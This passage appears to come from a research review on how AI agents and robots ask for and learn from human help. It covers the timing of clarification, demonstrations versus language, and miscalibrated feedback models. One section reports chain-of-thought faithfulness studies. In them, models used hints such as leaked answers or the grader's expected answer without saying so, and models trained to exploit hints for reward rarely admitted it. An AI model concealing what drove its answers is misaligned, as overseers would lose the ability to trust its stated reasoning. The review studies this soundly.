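The mentor in these theorems always answers with an action, so the algorithm decides when to ask but not whether a description, a hint or a subgoal would be better. It also assumes that the agent observes the complete situation and measures similarity without error. Plaut and colleagues compare the second assumption to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has built yet, and they don't consider the algorithm ready for practical use. A robot that mistakes a coat stand for a statue could also mistake a steep staircase for one it knows and fail to ask for help.

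## Why does the most useful help change with the situation?

The best form of help depends on what the agent lacks, what it can understand, what the helper can perceive and express, and how far the agent has already committed to a course of action. For example, Nguyen and colleagues' robot gained most from state descriptions when it started in a new part of a familiar house, from goal descriptions when it had to find a new kind of object, and from subgoals when the whole house was new, even though the helper knew the same things in all three cases.

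### What the agent lacks

A robot that already knows the cooker is in the kitchen gains nothing from being told again, and what a robot lacks changes as it learns. This is why Fitzgerald and colleagues' robot usually moved from a demonstration to comparisons. The value of an answer also depends on what is wrong with the instructions. *AM-Bench* (2026), a study of language-model agents with incomplete instructions, estimates that an answer about the goal would raise success by 17.4 percentage points more when the goal is missing than when it is ambiguous.

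The help an agent needs also depends on how long it will have to act alone. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) compares instructions, which name an action, with descriptions of what the speaker values. In its example, a guide teaches someone to forage for mushrooms. The nine kinds of mushroom differ in colour and pattern, and the learner picks one from each patch of three. The guide can give an instruction, such as "pick the spotted red one", or a description, such as "blue ones are bad".

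If the learner will make H choices after hearing the message, its average worth per choice is

U = (1/H) × U_now + (1 − 1/H) × U_later,

where U_now is the reward the learner can expect in the present patch and U_later is the reward in a random later one. For the present patch, nothing beats an instruction, because the guide simply names the best mushroom. But any particular kind grows in only a third of the patches. Elsewhere, a learner who takes the instruction literally has to pick at random. The description helps wherever blue mushrooms grow.

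Suppose the instruction is worth 3 points now and 0.5 in each later patch, while the description is worth 2 points now and 1.5 in each later patch. The instruction is better for a single choice, and the two are equal over two choices. Over five choices, the description averages 1.6 points per choice and the instruction averages 1.0.

In one simulation, a guide who expected the learner to make many more choices described green mushrooms, although this was irrelevant to the patch in front of the learner. A learner who assumed every remark was about the present patch would misunderstand this guide. Sumers and colleagues therefore model a learner who infers both what the guide values and how far ahead the guide is planning.

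The mushroom model leaves out part of a household robot's problem. In the model, each choice is separate, so a bad pick never makes the next patch worse, and the learner understands every word.

### What the agent can understand

A learner can apply a general rule to new cases if it understands the rule's terms. With a demonstration, it has to work out the rule for itself. *Show or tell?* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2023) compared the two in a game for pairs of people, which 416 people completed in the first experiment. The learner had eight seconds per round to steer a figure around a screen and collect shapes, each worth plus or minus one point. The shapes were blue or pink, square or triangular, and solid or hollow. The learner could see these features but not the points, while the teacher could see both.

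After each of the ten rounds, the teacher either sent chat messages or replayed the round while the learner watched. At the end, the learner had to say whether each of the eight kinds of object was good or bad. The simplest rules, such as "blue is good", depended on one feature. An intermediate rule might be that solid pink shapes and hollow blue ones are good, and the hardest rules were more complicated.

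Learners knew more after chat than after demonstrations, and the gap widened as the rules became harder. The coefficients of the study's statistical model imply that, compared with demonstrations, chat multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 1.2 for the simplest rules, 2.3 for the intermediate ones and 3.6 for the hardest. Learners did worse on harder rules with both methods.

People who learned from demonstrations also tended to infer a simpler rule than the true one. If the teacher collected mostly triangles, the learner might conclude that all triangles were good. The statistical evidence for this is weak (p = 0.045). Some teachers may also have simplified the hardest rules on purpose.

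In a second experiment, participants rated the game's difficulty. With intermediate rules, teachers who gave demonstrations found the game easy, but their learners found it hard. Three quarters of these demonstrations earned the highest possible score, so learners saw a lot of good play but perhaps few examples chosen to make the rule clear. In Ho and colleagues' tile experiment, described earlier, people took detours to make their meaning clear. Such demonstrations might have compared better with chat.

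People start such a game with shared words such as "pink" and "hollow", which may explain the advantage of language. *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems* (Yu, Goodman and Mu, 2023) instead used neural networks that started with no common language. A teacher network received the values of several colours and shapes and had to prepare a student network to pick the best of three objects. The teacher could send either ten symbols or two demonstrations of itself making such a choice. The symbols came from a vocabulary of 80, and the two networks developed their meanings during training.

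With three colours and three shapes, demonstrations worked better than language for combinations of values that the teacher hadn't met in training. As the numbers of colours and shapes rose towards six each, students did worse with demonstrations, and language became the better form of help. Yu and colleagues suggest that this is because the number of possible demonstrations grows much faster than the number of facts to convey. Going from three colours and three shapes to six of each raises the number of different sets of three objects from 84 to 7,140, but the number of values only from six to twelve.

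The result for the simplest task may have another cause. Three colours and three shapes allow only 36 combinations of values, and the networks trained on about 29 of them. The networks that used language did well on those but not on the rest, so the problem may have been too little variety in training rather than the difficulty of the task. The experiment shows that language can become the better method even when the networks start with no words in common. But each pair played 128,000 games together during training, so the experiment does not show that an owner and a new robot could develop such a language quickly.

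### What the helper can perceive and express

An owner who guides a robot by phone may know where the cooker is but not what the robot's camera shows. Sumers, Ho and Griffiths (2020), in *Show or Tell?*, studied this kind of mismatch with 164 pairs of people playing an earlier version of the shape game. In this version, objects were worth between −10 and 10 points, depending on their shape and colour. Some teachers could see the learner's screen beside their own. Others saw only what each object was worth, without its shape or colour. The table gives the learners' average final scores.

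| | Teacher saw shapes and colours | Teacher saw only the values |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 100 (42 pairs) | 59 (39 pairs) |
| Demonstration | 98 (36 pairs) | 105 (47 pairs) |

People who played without a teacher also averaged 59, so chat from teachers who couldn't see the shapes and colours was no better on average than no teaching. Demonstrations worked about equally well whether or not the teacher could see them, because a teacher can collect the most valuable objects without knowing what they look like to the learner.

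Chat failed because teachers who couldn't see the learner's screen mostly referred to positions, as in "top left corner is the best". Like the instruction to pick a particular mushroom, these messages didn't carry over to later choices, because the next round put different objects in those positions. Teachers who could see the screen named features instead, as in "pink is high positive".

When the teacher could see everything, learners scored almost the same whether they were taught through chat or demonstrations, but they learned different things. Only those taught through chat gave enough weight to the best combination of shape and colour. Those who watched demonstrations relied more on the broader rule that circles are good, which was rough but evidently enough to score well.

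Sumers and colleagues suggest starting with demonstrations and then making specific corrections in words. A theorem by Bıyık and colleagues supports a similar order, demonstrations before comparisons, on different grounds.

In their second experiment, which 568 people completed, Sumers and colleagues (2023) tested whether language had done well in the first because teachers could name features. They hid the shapes, colours and fill from half the groups of teachers but left the points visible. This greatly reduced how much learners knew after chat but had little effect after demonstrations.

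Demonstrations taught the simple rules well and the intermediate ones poorly, whether or not the teacher could see the features. Chat taught both well, but only when the features were visible. Without visible features, chat eventually taught the simple rules, but learners earned fewer points along the way than those who watched demonstrations.

The teachers who couldn't see the features could in principle have conveyed more than a demonstration does, as one did by listing the value of every object in every round. Most didn't do anything that laborious, although as a group they sent more text than the teachers who could see the features.

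In all these experiments, the learner could not reply to the teacher. A reply such as "I see pink and blue shapes" might have solved much of the problem. The rules were also easy to put into words once the teacher could see the features. But in dance, sport and surgery, people still teach by demonstration despite having large specialist vocabularies.

A helper can also have the right vocabulary but too little knowledge. Yu and colleagues simulated this by training teachers on a smaller share of the possible combinations of values. When teachers had trained on only 5% of the combinations, students did no better than chance if they learned from demonstrations, but well above chance if they learned from language.

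In the run the researchers examined closely, however, the language teacher with the least training used only two different messages. Each message could therefore convey at most one bit, which is enough to steer a student towards roughly the right objects but far too little to describe all the objects' values.

Language was fragile in the experiments with people and robust in the simulation because the teachers had different weaknesses. The people knew the values but couldn't see the features they needed to state a general rule. The poorly trained networks could still refer to every colour and shape, so even a vague message applied to objects the student hadn't seen.

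### How far the agent has committed itself

An answer can be correct and clear but arrive too late. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that spends 30 actions building the wrong table for a quarterly report because it assumes calendar quarters when the user meant fiscal quarters. Being told this at the second action would have saved that work.

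Gulati and colleagues propose a limit on what late information can be worth:

VOI(t) ≤ VOI(0) × (1 − C(t)).

VOI(t), the value of information, is how much receiving the missing information at time t improves the success rate. C(t) is the agent's *commitment*, defined as the share of its actions so far, from 0 to 1, that depend on that information. An answer that would raise the success rate by 40 points at the start can raise it by at most 20 points if it arrives when C is 0.5.

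As C is defined, it is already 1 if the agent's first action depends on the goal. The formula then implies that information about the goal is useless, even with a hundred actions still to come. The limit makes more sense if C is the share of the whole task that the agent has already done and can't undo. Gulati and colleagues never measure C, so their experiment tests the predictions they draw from the formula rather than the formula itself.

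Information about the goal is predicted to lose value quickly as a task proceeds, because every later action depends on the goal. Information about inputs, such as where the data is, should lose value more slowly, because only some actions depend on it and an agent can often find it by exploring. For example, an agent can find the customer records by looking through the tables in a database, but that won't reveal whether the user wanted a CSV file.

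#### What happened when the information came late

The researchers took 84 task variants from which somebody had removed a piece of information. They came from three benchmarks:

- MCP-Atlas tests the use of software tools in short tasks of 6 to 20 actions.
- TheAgentCompany simulates office work in tasks of 6 to 49 actions.
- SWE-Bench Pro uses real software bugs that take between 1 and 121 actions to fix.

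GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash attempted all the tasks, and DeepSeek V3.2 attempted only those from MCP-Atlas. Each model tried every variant three times under each of seven conditions, for a total of 6,048 runs. In one condition, the model received full instructions, and in another it never received the missing information. In the other five, it received the information after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the number of actions it usually needed with full instructions. The information came as a casual message, such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." The agents couldn't ask for it.

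The table covers two of the benchmarks. A task counts as a success if at least one of the three attempts worked, so the figures are higher than the success rate of a single attempt. The sample size n is the number of model and task-variant pairs. The first and last columns of results can include up to four more pairs.

| Missing information | n | Full instructions | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Never |
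|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MCP-Atlas** | | | | | | | | |
| Goal | 18 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Input | 28 | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Constraint (a rule or limit) | 23 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Context | 5 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| **SWE-Bench Pro** | | | | | | | | |
| Goal | 21 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
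| Input | 24 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Constraint | 31 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| Context | 12 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.75 |

The effect is clearest for goals on MCP-Atlas. Agents that learned the goal at 10% did almost as well as those with full instructions, but those that learned it at 70% did no better than agents that never learned it. Success fell from 14 of 18 pairs to 9 at 30% and 7 at 70%.

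In one of these tasks, the user wanted data in a format suitable for a spreadsheet, but the models chose JSON by default. When the message about CSV came 10% of the way through, they used CSV from the start. When it came at 50%, two of the three models had to discard three to five actions. By 90%, all three had finished in the wrong format.

The paper's abstract overstates these results by claiming that information about the goal loses nearly all its value after 10% of the task. At 30%, it still added 0.10 to the success rate, about a quarter of what it added at 10%. The researchers also found a statistically significant benefit at 30% on tasks that agents fail without the information.

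The abstract also claims that any type of information does more harm than good if it arrives after the midpoint, but the results on the three benchmarks are mixed. In the 22 results for information that arrived 70% or 90% of the way through, agents did better with the information than without it in 12, equally well in four and worse in six. On SWE-Bench Pro, they did better in all eight late results. For example, their success rate was 0.68 with constraints given at 90% and 0.56 without them.

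The largest late shortfall outside the tiny context group was for inputs on MCP-Atlas, 0.25 at 90% compared with 0.33, a difference of about two pairs out of 28. The researchers tested only for benefits, not for harm. Late information can still cause damage in individual cases, as when some agents learned halfway through a budget report that the figures should be in thousands, tried to rescale what they had already written, and introduced rounding errors.

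#### Does the type of information set the deadline?

On MCP-Atlas, delaying information about inputs reduced success more slowly than delaying information about goals, as Gulati and colleagues had predicted. But information about inputs also helped less to begin with. When given at the 10% point, it added 0.13 to the success rate, compared with 0.38 for goals. By the 30% point, both types had lost about three quarters of that gain. At 50%, inputs kept 23% of it and goals 11%, but the remaining gain for inputs was equivalent to less than one pair out of 28.

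On SWE-Bench Pro, the order is reversed. Information about the goal given at the 90% point still provided 63% of the gain it provided at the 10% point, compared with only 32% for information about inputs. Results on TheAgentCompany are inconclusive, because even agents with full instructions succeeded on at most 29% of its tasks. Information about the goal made no clear difference there at any point. The evidence that information about the goal must come earlier than information about inputs therefore comes from one benchmark with a few dozen pairs.

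The idea of commitment fits the difference between benchmarks better than it fits the difference between types of information. MCP-Atlas tasks are short and usually have one right approach, so a wrong start uses up much of the task. A programming agent, by contrast, can edit a file again, and if it can undo its work, commitment stays low however late the answer comes.

Part of the difference may also come from how the messages were timed. In some SWE-Bench Pro tasks, a model with full instructions needed only one action, so all five messages came at that action. The benchmark's figures for late information therefore include some information that wasn't late.

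Gulati and colleagues conclude that timing depends mostly on the task, because the models' results were strongly correlated on TheAgentCompany (0.78 to 0.87). Those correlations compare success rates, so they would also be high if the models found the same tasks difficult. The correlations were lower across all three benchmarks, ranging from 0.34 to 0.67.

Late information wasted effort even where it didn't lower success. One measure of this is the share of actions taken before the message that didn't appear in a run with full instructions. When the message came 90% of the way through the run instead of 10%, that share rose from zero to 21.7% on TheAgentCompany and from 38.4% to 52.9% on MCP-Atlas. These figures are upper limits on the wasted effort, since some of the extra actions were useful exploration.

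#### When the models asked by themselves

The researchers also ran 300 sessions, 100 per model, in which agents could ask a simulated user for the missing information. The sessions covered seven tasks from TheAgentCompany. In the instructions, the researchers warned the agents that critical information might be missing and told them to ask for it.

| Model | Sessions with a question | Average point of first question | Questions in total | Successful sessions |
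|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 43% of the way through | 89 | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% | 50% of the way through | 23 | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | Never asked | 0 | Not given |

Gulati and colleagues conclude that no model asked within the best window, which they put at the first 10% of the task for goals. They derived that window mainly from MCP-Atlas, but these sessions used tasks from TheAgentCompany, where supplying the goal early hadn't helped. Asking late may have wasted some effort, but the experiment doesn't show that it lowered success.

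The success rates don't show that asking less is better either, because the two models differ in much more than how often they ask. GPT-5.2 tended to ask more specific questions than Claude, such as whether to use fiscal or calendar data. The researchers hypothesize that the quality of an agent's questions may matter more than how often it asks.

Asking early is also harder than receiving information early. In the main experiment, the researchers knew what was missing and could supply it after the agent's first action. But an agent may have to start work and open the files before it discovers that "Q1" could mean two things. In the free-running sessions, 72% of first questions came between a quarter and halfway through.

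## What goes wrong when help is mistaken or misread?

An agent can get help at the right time and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. It may assume that a person giving a clumsy demonstration meant to do everything they did, or it may be unable to represent what the person cares about. It may also follow a hint but give other reasons for its answer. If it trained with a simulated helper, it may misread a real one.

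### Trusting people's feedback too much

Many researchers have set β, the choice model's measure of a person's reliability, to 1. Ghosal and colleagues tested how much this harms learning on small simulated grids, where a robot had to work out how much a person valued squares of each colour. They varied how reliable the simulated people were and tested demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops separately.

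One robot assumed β = 1, another knew the true value, and a third estimated it in a calibration round. In that round, the simulated person gave five pieces of feedback while pursuing each of four known reward functions. Every robot then received five pieces of feedback about an unknown reward function, and the researchers measured how much reward each robot lost by acting on its best estimate of that function.

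When people were very unreliable, the robot that assumed β = 1 lost significantly more reward than the one that estimated β, which did about as well as the robot that knew the true value. Underestimating β did much less harm than overestimating it.

A variation on the laundry robot example shows why. The kitchen route is now worth 1.8 to every owner instead of 1, while an owner's favourite route is still worth 2. After the owner demonstrates the hallway route, the robot should copy it only if its belief in "speed" is above 0.9. Otherwise it should take the kitchen route.

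| Owner's true β | β the robot assumes | Robot's belief in "speed" | Route it takes | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.73 | Kitchen | 1.80 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.998 | Hallway | 1.46 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.998 | Hallway | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.73 | Kitchen | 1.80 |

Overestimating β loses 0.34 points here, and underestimating it loses 0.20. More feedback also reduces the loss from underestimating. After three demonstrations of the hallway, even the cautious robot, which underestimates β, reaches a belief of 0.95 and takes the hallway. A couple of slips can swing the overconfident robot, which overestimates β, from near certainty about one wish to near certainty about the other.

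Ghosal and colleagues prove a more general version. If people never make mistakes, the true reward function is always among those that best explain their choices, whatever β the robot assumes. If a person picks an option that falls short of the best by Δ, the robot thinks the true reward function would have produced that choice with a probability of at most

exp(−β̂Δ),

where β̂ is the value the robot assumes. For a shortfall of 2, this limit is 0.37 with β̂ = 0.5 but only 0.002 with β̂ = 3, so a single slip can almost rule out the truth. They recommend estimating β separately for each type of feedback and guessing low when that isn't possible.

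Estimating β works less well when people consistently err in the same direction. The researchers simulated people who undervalued later rewards, people who focused on the most intense moments, and people who were too optimistic or pessimistic about what would happen. For demonstrations, a fitted β helped with the first two biases but not with optimism or pessimism. The robot with a fitted β also often did much worse than one that knew the exact bias. A β fitted to optimistic behaviour on one reward function didn't work well for others. When people were extremely short-sighted, their behaviour fit every candidate reward function about equally well, so the robot couldn't identify the true one.

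When the robot also chooses its questions, a wrong β can make it ask poor questions or misread the answers. In one simulation, demonstrations were the most reliable of the three types of feedback, and the robot overestimated how reliable all three were. Misreading the answers caused much of the harm in that case.

Calibration is awkward in practice because someone has to ask the owner to pursue a goal that isn't their own. Ghosal and colleagues used calibration to find out whether β matters, and they leave open how a household robot would measure β.

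### Missing the concept behind a choice

An owner may answer every question carefully and still teach the robot the wrong thing. Suppose the owner prefers the longer route past the kitchen because a baby is asleep off the hallway. The robot was built to consider only a route's length and its distance from the furniture, so it concludes that the owner likes long routes. If each such answer is 2.7 times as likely from someone who likes long routes as from someone who likes short ones, the probability the robot assigns to this conclusion rises from 0.5 to 0.73 after one answer and 0.99 after five. It will then take long routes even when the house is empty. A better estimate of β wouldn't help, because the answers are consistent with the wrong explanation.

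Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, produced this failure with a robot arm and 500 simulated people. The people differed in how much they cared about three *features*, or measurable properties of the arm's motion: its distance from a bowl, its height above the table and its distance from a ball. Each person gave one demonstration and then answered 10 comparison questions.

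The robot used DemPref, a method by Bıyık and colleagues that learns first from demonstrations and then from comparisons. It learned well when it had all three features. When the researchers removed one feature at a time, the robot's performance got worse as it received more comparisons, because it treated answers about the missing feature as evidence about the other two.

Their alternative does without a list of features. A neural network receives the state of the scene, such as the positions of the arm and the objects, and learns to score it directly:

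1. The method takes the path a person demonstrated and bends it slightly at random to make many similar paths.
2. The network learns to score the person's path above these variations. For a correction, it also learns to score the new stretch above the robot's original one, and for a comparison, the chosen path above the rejected one.
3. The method trains three such networks. If the robot can choose its comparisons, it looks for pairs of paths on which each network is confident but the networks disagree.
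4. An optimizer finds the path with the highest total score, so the arm doesn't have to learn by trial and error next to a person.

Step 2 uses the choice model with two options and β = 1, so the method still assumes that a person's path is usually better than its variations.

This method produced better paths than DemPref when one feature was missing. DemPref did better when all three features were available, because it had only three weights to learn, while the network had to learn what mattered from scratch.

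Mehta and Losey found a similar pattern with demonstrations and corrections. They compared their method with Coactive, which assumes that its list of features is complete, and FERL, which allows for missing features and asks people to demonstrate them. The table shows how their method compared after 20 inputs from each of 10 simulated people.

| What the robot knew | Keep close to the table | Avoid the laptop | Keep the cup upright |
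|---|---|---|---|
| All features | No clear difference | Worse than FERL, no clear difference from Coactive | Worse than both |
| One feature missing | Better than FERL, no clear difference from Coactive | Better than both | Better than both |
| No features | Better than both | Better than both | Better than both |

FERL lost in the lower two rows even though it received 10 extra demonstrations for each missing feature. Designers should therefore supply the features themselves if they know exactly which ones users will care about. Otherwise, they have good reason to let the robot learn from the raw state.

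In another study, 15 people taught a real robot arm. The new method matched what they intended better than all three other methods on one task, and better than two of the three on the other tasks. But none of the four methods had a list of features, so this study doesn't test whether the new method copes better when such a list is incomplete.

The network also can't learn about anything missing from its input. If the state includes the furniture's position but nothing about sound or sleeping babies, the robot will still misread the owner's choice. With this remedy, nobody has to name the right concept in advance, but somebody still has to give the robot the sensors and data to learn it.

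### Hints that leave no trace in the reasons

The owner of a household robot can watch where it goes, but the user of a language-model agent often relies on the reasons it gives for its actions. Those reasons may leave out help that changed the outcome, as happened with the agents that presented a user's suggestion as their own hypothesis.

In 2025, Anthropic researchers measured how often this happens. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that pointed to one of the options. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the model acknowledged the hint in its *chain of thought*, the reasoning text it writes before answering. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Models that had learned through reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward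 mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Young then ran a larger test on 12 models whose parameters are publicly available, using 498 questions and six types of hint, all pointing to wrong answers. The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the cases where it changed their answer. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The number of parameters a model used at each step explained very little of the difference between models.

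DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of the hints, nearly twice Anthropic's figure. This doesn't show that the model had become more open, because the two studies judged the reasoning differently and Young's hints were more explicit, which may have made them easier to mention. The company running the model may also have updated it. *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* reports another figure for the same model, 59%.

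The choice of classifier alone can greatly change the measured faithfulness rate. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied three classifiers to the same data and got overall rates of 74.4%, 82.6% and 69.7%. Some accept any mention of the hint, while others require the reasoning to depend on it. For DeepSeek-R1, switching from the strictest classifier to the most lenient raised the rate from 74.8% to 94.8%. Percentages from different studies therefore can't be compared unless the studies used the same classifier.

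The type of hint mattered too. The table leaves out the sixth type, which only moved the suggested option to the top of the list.

| What the model read | Answers changed | Hint acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| It chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Data tags list this option as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
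| The automatic grader expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorized access | 3,232 | 79.4% |

An expert's opinion is the closest of these to ordinary help, and models failed to mention it nearly half the time. They were much more likely to mention a leaked answer. The lowest figure, in the first row, may be too low. Young counted every switch to the suggested option as an effect of the hint, but some answers change between runs anyway. Moving the option to the top, without any hint in words, changed 186 answers. If about as many of the 650 switches in the first row had nothing to do with the hint, the models acknowledged the hint in about half of the rest.

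All these hints were misleading, while a real helper usually tries to give good ones. *Examining the Faithfulness of Deepseek R1's Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Cornish and Rogers, 2025) tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles with a "dev note" that always gave A as the correct answer. The model mentioned the note in 283 of the 299 cases where A was wrong, but in only 2 of the 146 where A was right.

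The model solved all but one of the puzzles without a note, so it had little reason to mention a note that agreed with it. But with a note, it rechecked its reasoning on only 45% of the puzzles whose answer was A, compared with 62% without one. Someone reading the reasoning would see a confident solution and no sign that a note had made the model check its work less often.

A person who reads only the final answer sees even less. The models Young tested mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning texts but in only 28.6% of their final answers, by a rough keyword count. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), which uses the same data, reports that the reasoning mentioned the hint and the answer didn't in 55.4% of cases, ranging from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. Young concludes that models suppress the acknowledgement. A simpler explanation is that a short final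 answer leaves out most of the reasoning, and the figures don't distinguish between the two.

#### What a checker can conclude

A model's failure to mention a hint can be weak evidence that it didn't use the hint. Suppose a hint affects half of a model's answers, and the model never mentions the hint when it had no effect. If the model mentions 25% of the hints it uses, then silence lowers the probability that it used the hint only from 50% to 43%. If it mentions 89.9%, silence lowers the probability to 9%. A checker therefore needs to know how often the model mentions similar hints when it uses them, and the measured rate depends on the classifier.

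Reading several reasoning texts for the same question can help a checker find a hint that one text leaves out. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that some texts are merely incomplete, and measures how often at least one of several samples mentions the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the rate for one small model, gemma-3-4b-it, came close to 90% with 16 samples, while two other models stayed below 50%. When the hint was a pattern of black squares or a data tag, more samples barely helped. If no text mentions a hint, a checker can't tell from that alone whether more samples would help.

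*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, from the research organization METR, takes a more favourable view of reasoning texts. It compares them to a scratchpad that a model uses for memory and planning, and argues that most safety analyses may not need a complete account of every step. By the same reasoning, a user might learn a lot from an agent's plan for a long task, but much less from its stated reasons for a simple choice.

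The most direct way to check a hint's effect without relying on the agent's stated reasons is to run the agent several times with the hint and several times without it, then compare what it does. The researchers used this method to identify the hints that mattered. It takes a lot of time and compute for a long task, and it is impossible if the first run can't be undone. A simpler precaution is for helpers to record the advice they gave, so that they don't later mistake the agent's repetition of it for independent confirmation.

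### When the simulated helper isn't like a person

Researchers often train agents with simulated helpers, such as the cooperative and uncooperative programs that answered Nguyen and colleagues' robot. A language model can give more natural replies than these programs, but it may still differ from a person in when and how it helps.

*AI Assistants Overassist* (Teo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) compared the two. The student was a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, not a person or an agent that acts in the world. The helper saw the student's reasoning 50 characters at a time and could interrupt once with a message. Four language models served as helpers on 1,500 mathematics problems, programming problems and brain teasers. Fifty people also served as helpers, each on six of 30 selected brain teasers. Half of them saw the reasoning piece by piece, and the other half read all of it before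 deciding whether to step in.

The table compares people and language models on those 30 brain teasers when they saw the reasoning piece by piece.

| | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Stepped in | 74% | 94% |
| Average point at which they did | 74% of the way through | 24% of the way through |
| Stepped in when the student would have been right anyway | 37% | 72% |
| Messages that revealed the full solution | 5.4% | 14.2% |
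| Messages that nearly gave the solution away | 29.7% | 45.1% |

The researchers found similar behaviour when the helper decided every 300 characters instead of every 50, when it worked with other students, and when it was told to intervene only if truly necessary. This makes it less likely that frequent chances to interrupt inflated the models' figures.

Giving the models more information changed their behaviour more than that instruction did. When they saw the whole attempt and a verdict on the answer, they stepped in on 71% of the brain teasers and never when the student was right. People who had read the whole attempt stepped in on 79%, including 40% of the ones the student got right. Some praised the student or pointed out a flawed step on the way to a correct answer. The two groups may not have had the same information, because the description of what people saw mentions the full reasoning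 but not the verdict.

These differences affect what an agent should infer from silence. The student answered 6 of the 30 brain teasers correctly without help. The figures in the table imply that the student was right about nine times in ten when a language model stayed silent, but only about half the time when a person did. An agent that learned from language models to treat silence as approval would be much too confident when a person stayed silent.

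Such an agent might also learn to wait for a nearly complete solution early in the task. A person would more often leave it to work alone for longer and then give it a smaller hint. Teo and colleagues didn't train an agent with either kind of helper, so their study doesn't show how much worse the agent would perform. The closest evidence comes from the object-finding robot described earlier, which did very poorly alone after training with a helper in every attempt.

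It isn't clear that people's help was better, because the researchers compared how people and models intervened but reported the effects on the student only for the models. Across all three subjects, 25.5% of the models' piecemeal interventions turned a wrong answer into a right one and 5.4% did the reverse. The help didn't reliably improve the student's answers to related problems. This was a limited test of learning, though, because the student's parameters never changed and it only had the earlier episode in its input.

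If an agent will work with people, its simulated helper needs to behave as people do, whether or not that is the best way to help. A designer could record how often a sample of users step in, when they do so and how much they reveal, then have a program impose those limits on the language model. Asking the model to hold back probably won't be enough, because that instruction changed little in this study. The designer would still have to test the trained agent with people, because a simulated helper can match people's timing and still make different mistakes.

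## How well do language-model agents ask for help today?

Language-model agents now complete tasks that would take a person hours, but people still step in often. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful agent tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. The figure covers six months of work by the company's own researchers. OpenAI doesn't report whether the agents asked for this help or the researchers noticed a problem and stepped in. This matters because someone has to keep watching an agent that doesn't ask for help.

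To study asking for help separately from task ability, researchers remove some information from tasks that agents can do and give the agents a way to ask for it.

### When one or two details are missing

Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, automated the removal:

1. A language model marks the pieces of information in an instruction. It estimates how much the task depends on each piece and how easily an agent could guess it.
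2. The program deletes one or two pieces.
3. Agents attempt the shortened task several times. The researchers call a variant *outcome-critical* if the agents always fail, *divergent* if results vary and *benign* if they always succeed.

They discard variants in which the deletion leaves a different but complete task. For example, deleting the age range from "Find all users between 18 and 34" leaves "Find all users", which an agent can carry out without asking anything.

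The final collection has 285 variants from MCP-Atlas, TheAgentCompany and SWE-Bench Pro, the three benchmarks in the timing study described earlier. A language model plays the user, answering questions about the deleted pieces and otherwise telling the agent to use its best judgement.

The table gives the percentage of tasks that each model solved at least once in three attempts.

| Model | Full instructions | Information missing | Missing, but the agent can ask | How often it asked |
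|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MCP-Atlas** | | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 47 | 78 | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100 | 46 | 72 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 42 | 74 | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87 | 39 | 71 | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93 | 44 | 65 | 50% |
| **SWE-Bench Pro** | | | | |
| GPT-5.2 | 88 | 69 | 91 | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96 | 79 | 79 | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93 | 69 | 73 | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87 | 73 | 72 | 0% |

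On MCP-Atlas, asking for help let the models recover between 43% and 67% of what they had lost. Three models scored 100 because a task qualified only if those three could solve it. On SWE-Bench Pro, only GPT-5.2 asked often, and only GPT-5.2 gained much. It scored slightly higher than with full instructions, though one score covers 75 original tasks and the other covers 100 variants of them.

Gains of a few points from letting agents ask questions may be due to chance. Gemini 3 Flash never asked a question on SWE-Bench Pro, yet its partial-credit score was 7 points higher in the runs where it could have asked. On TheAgentCompany, the gains in solved tasks were only 4 to 7 points for all five models.

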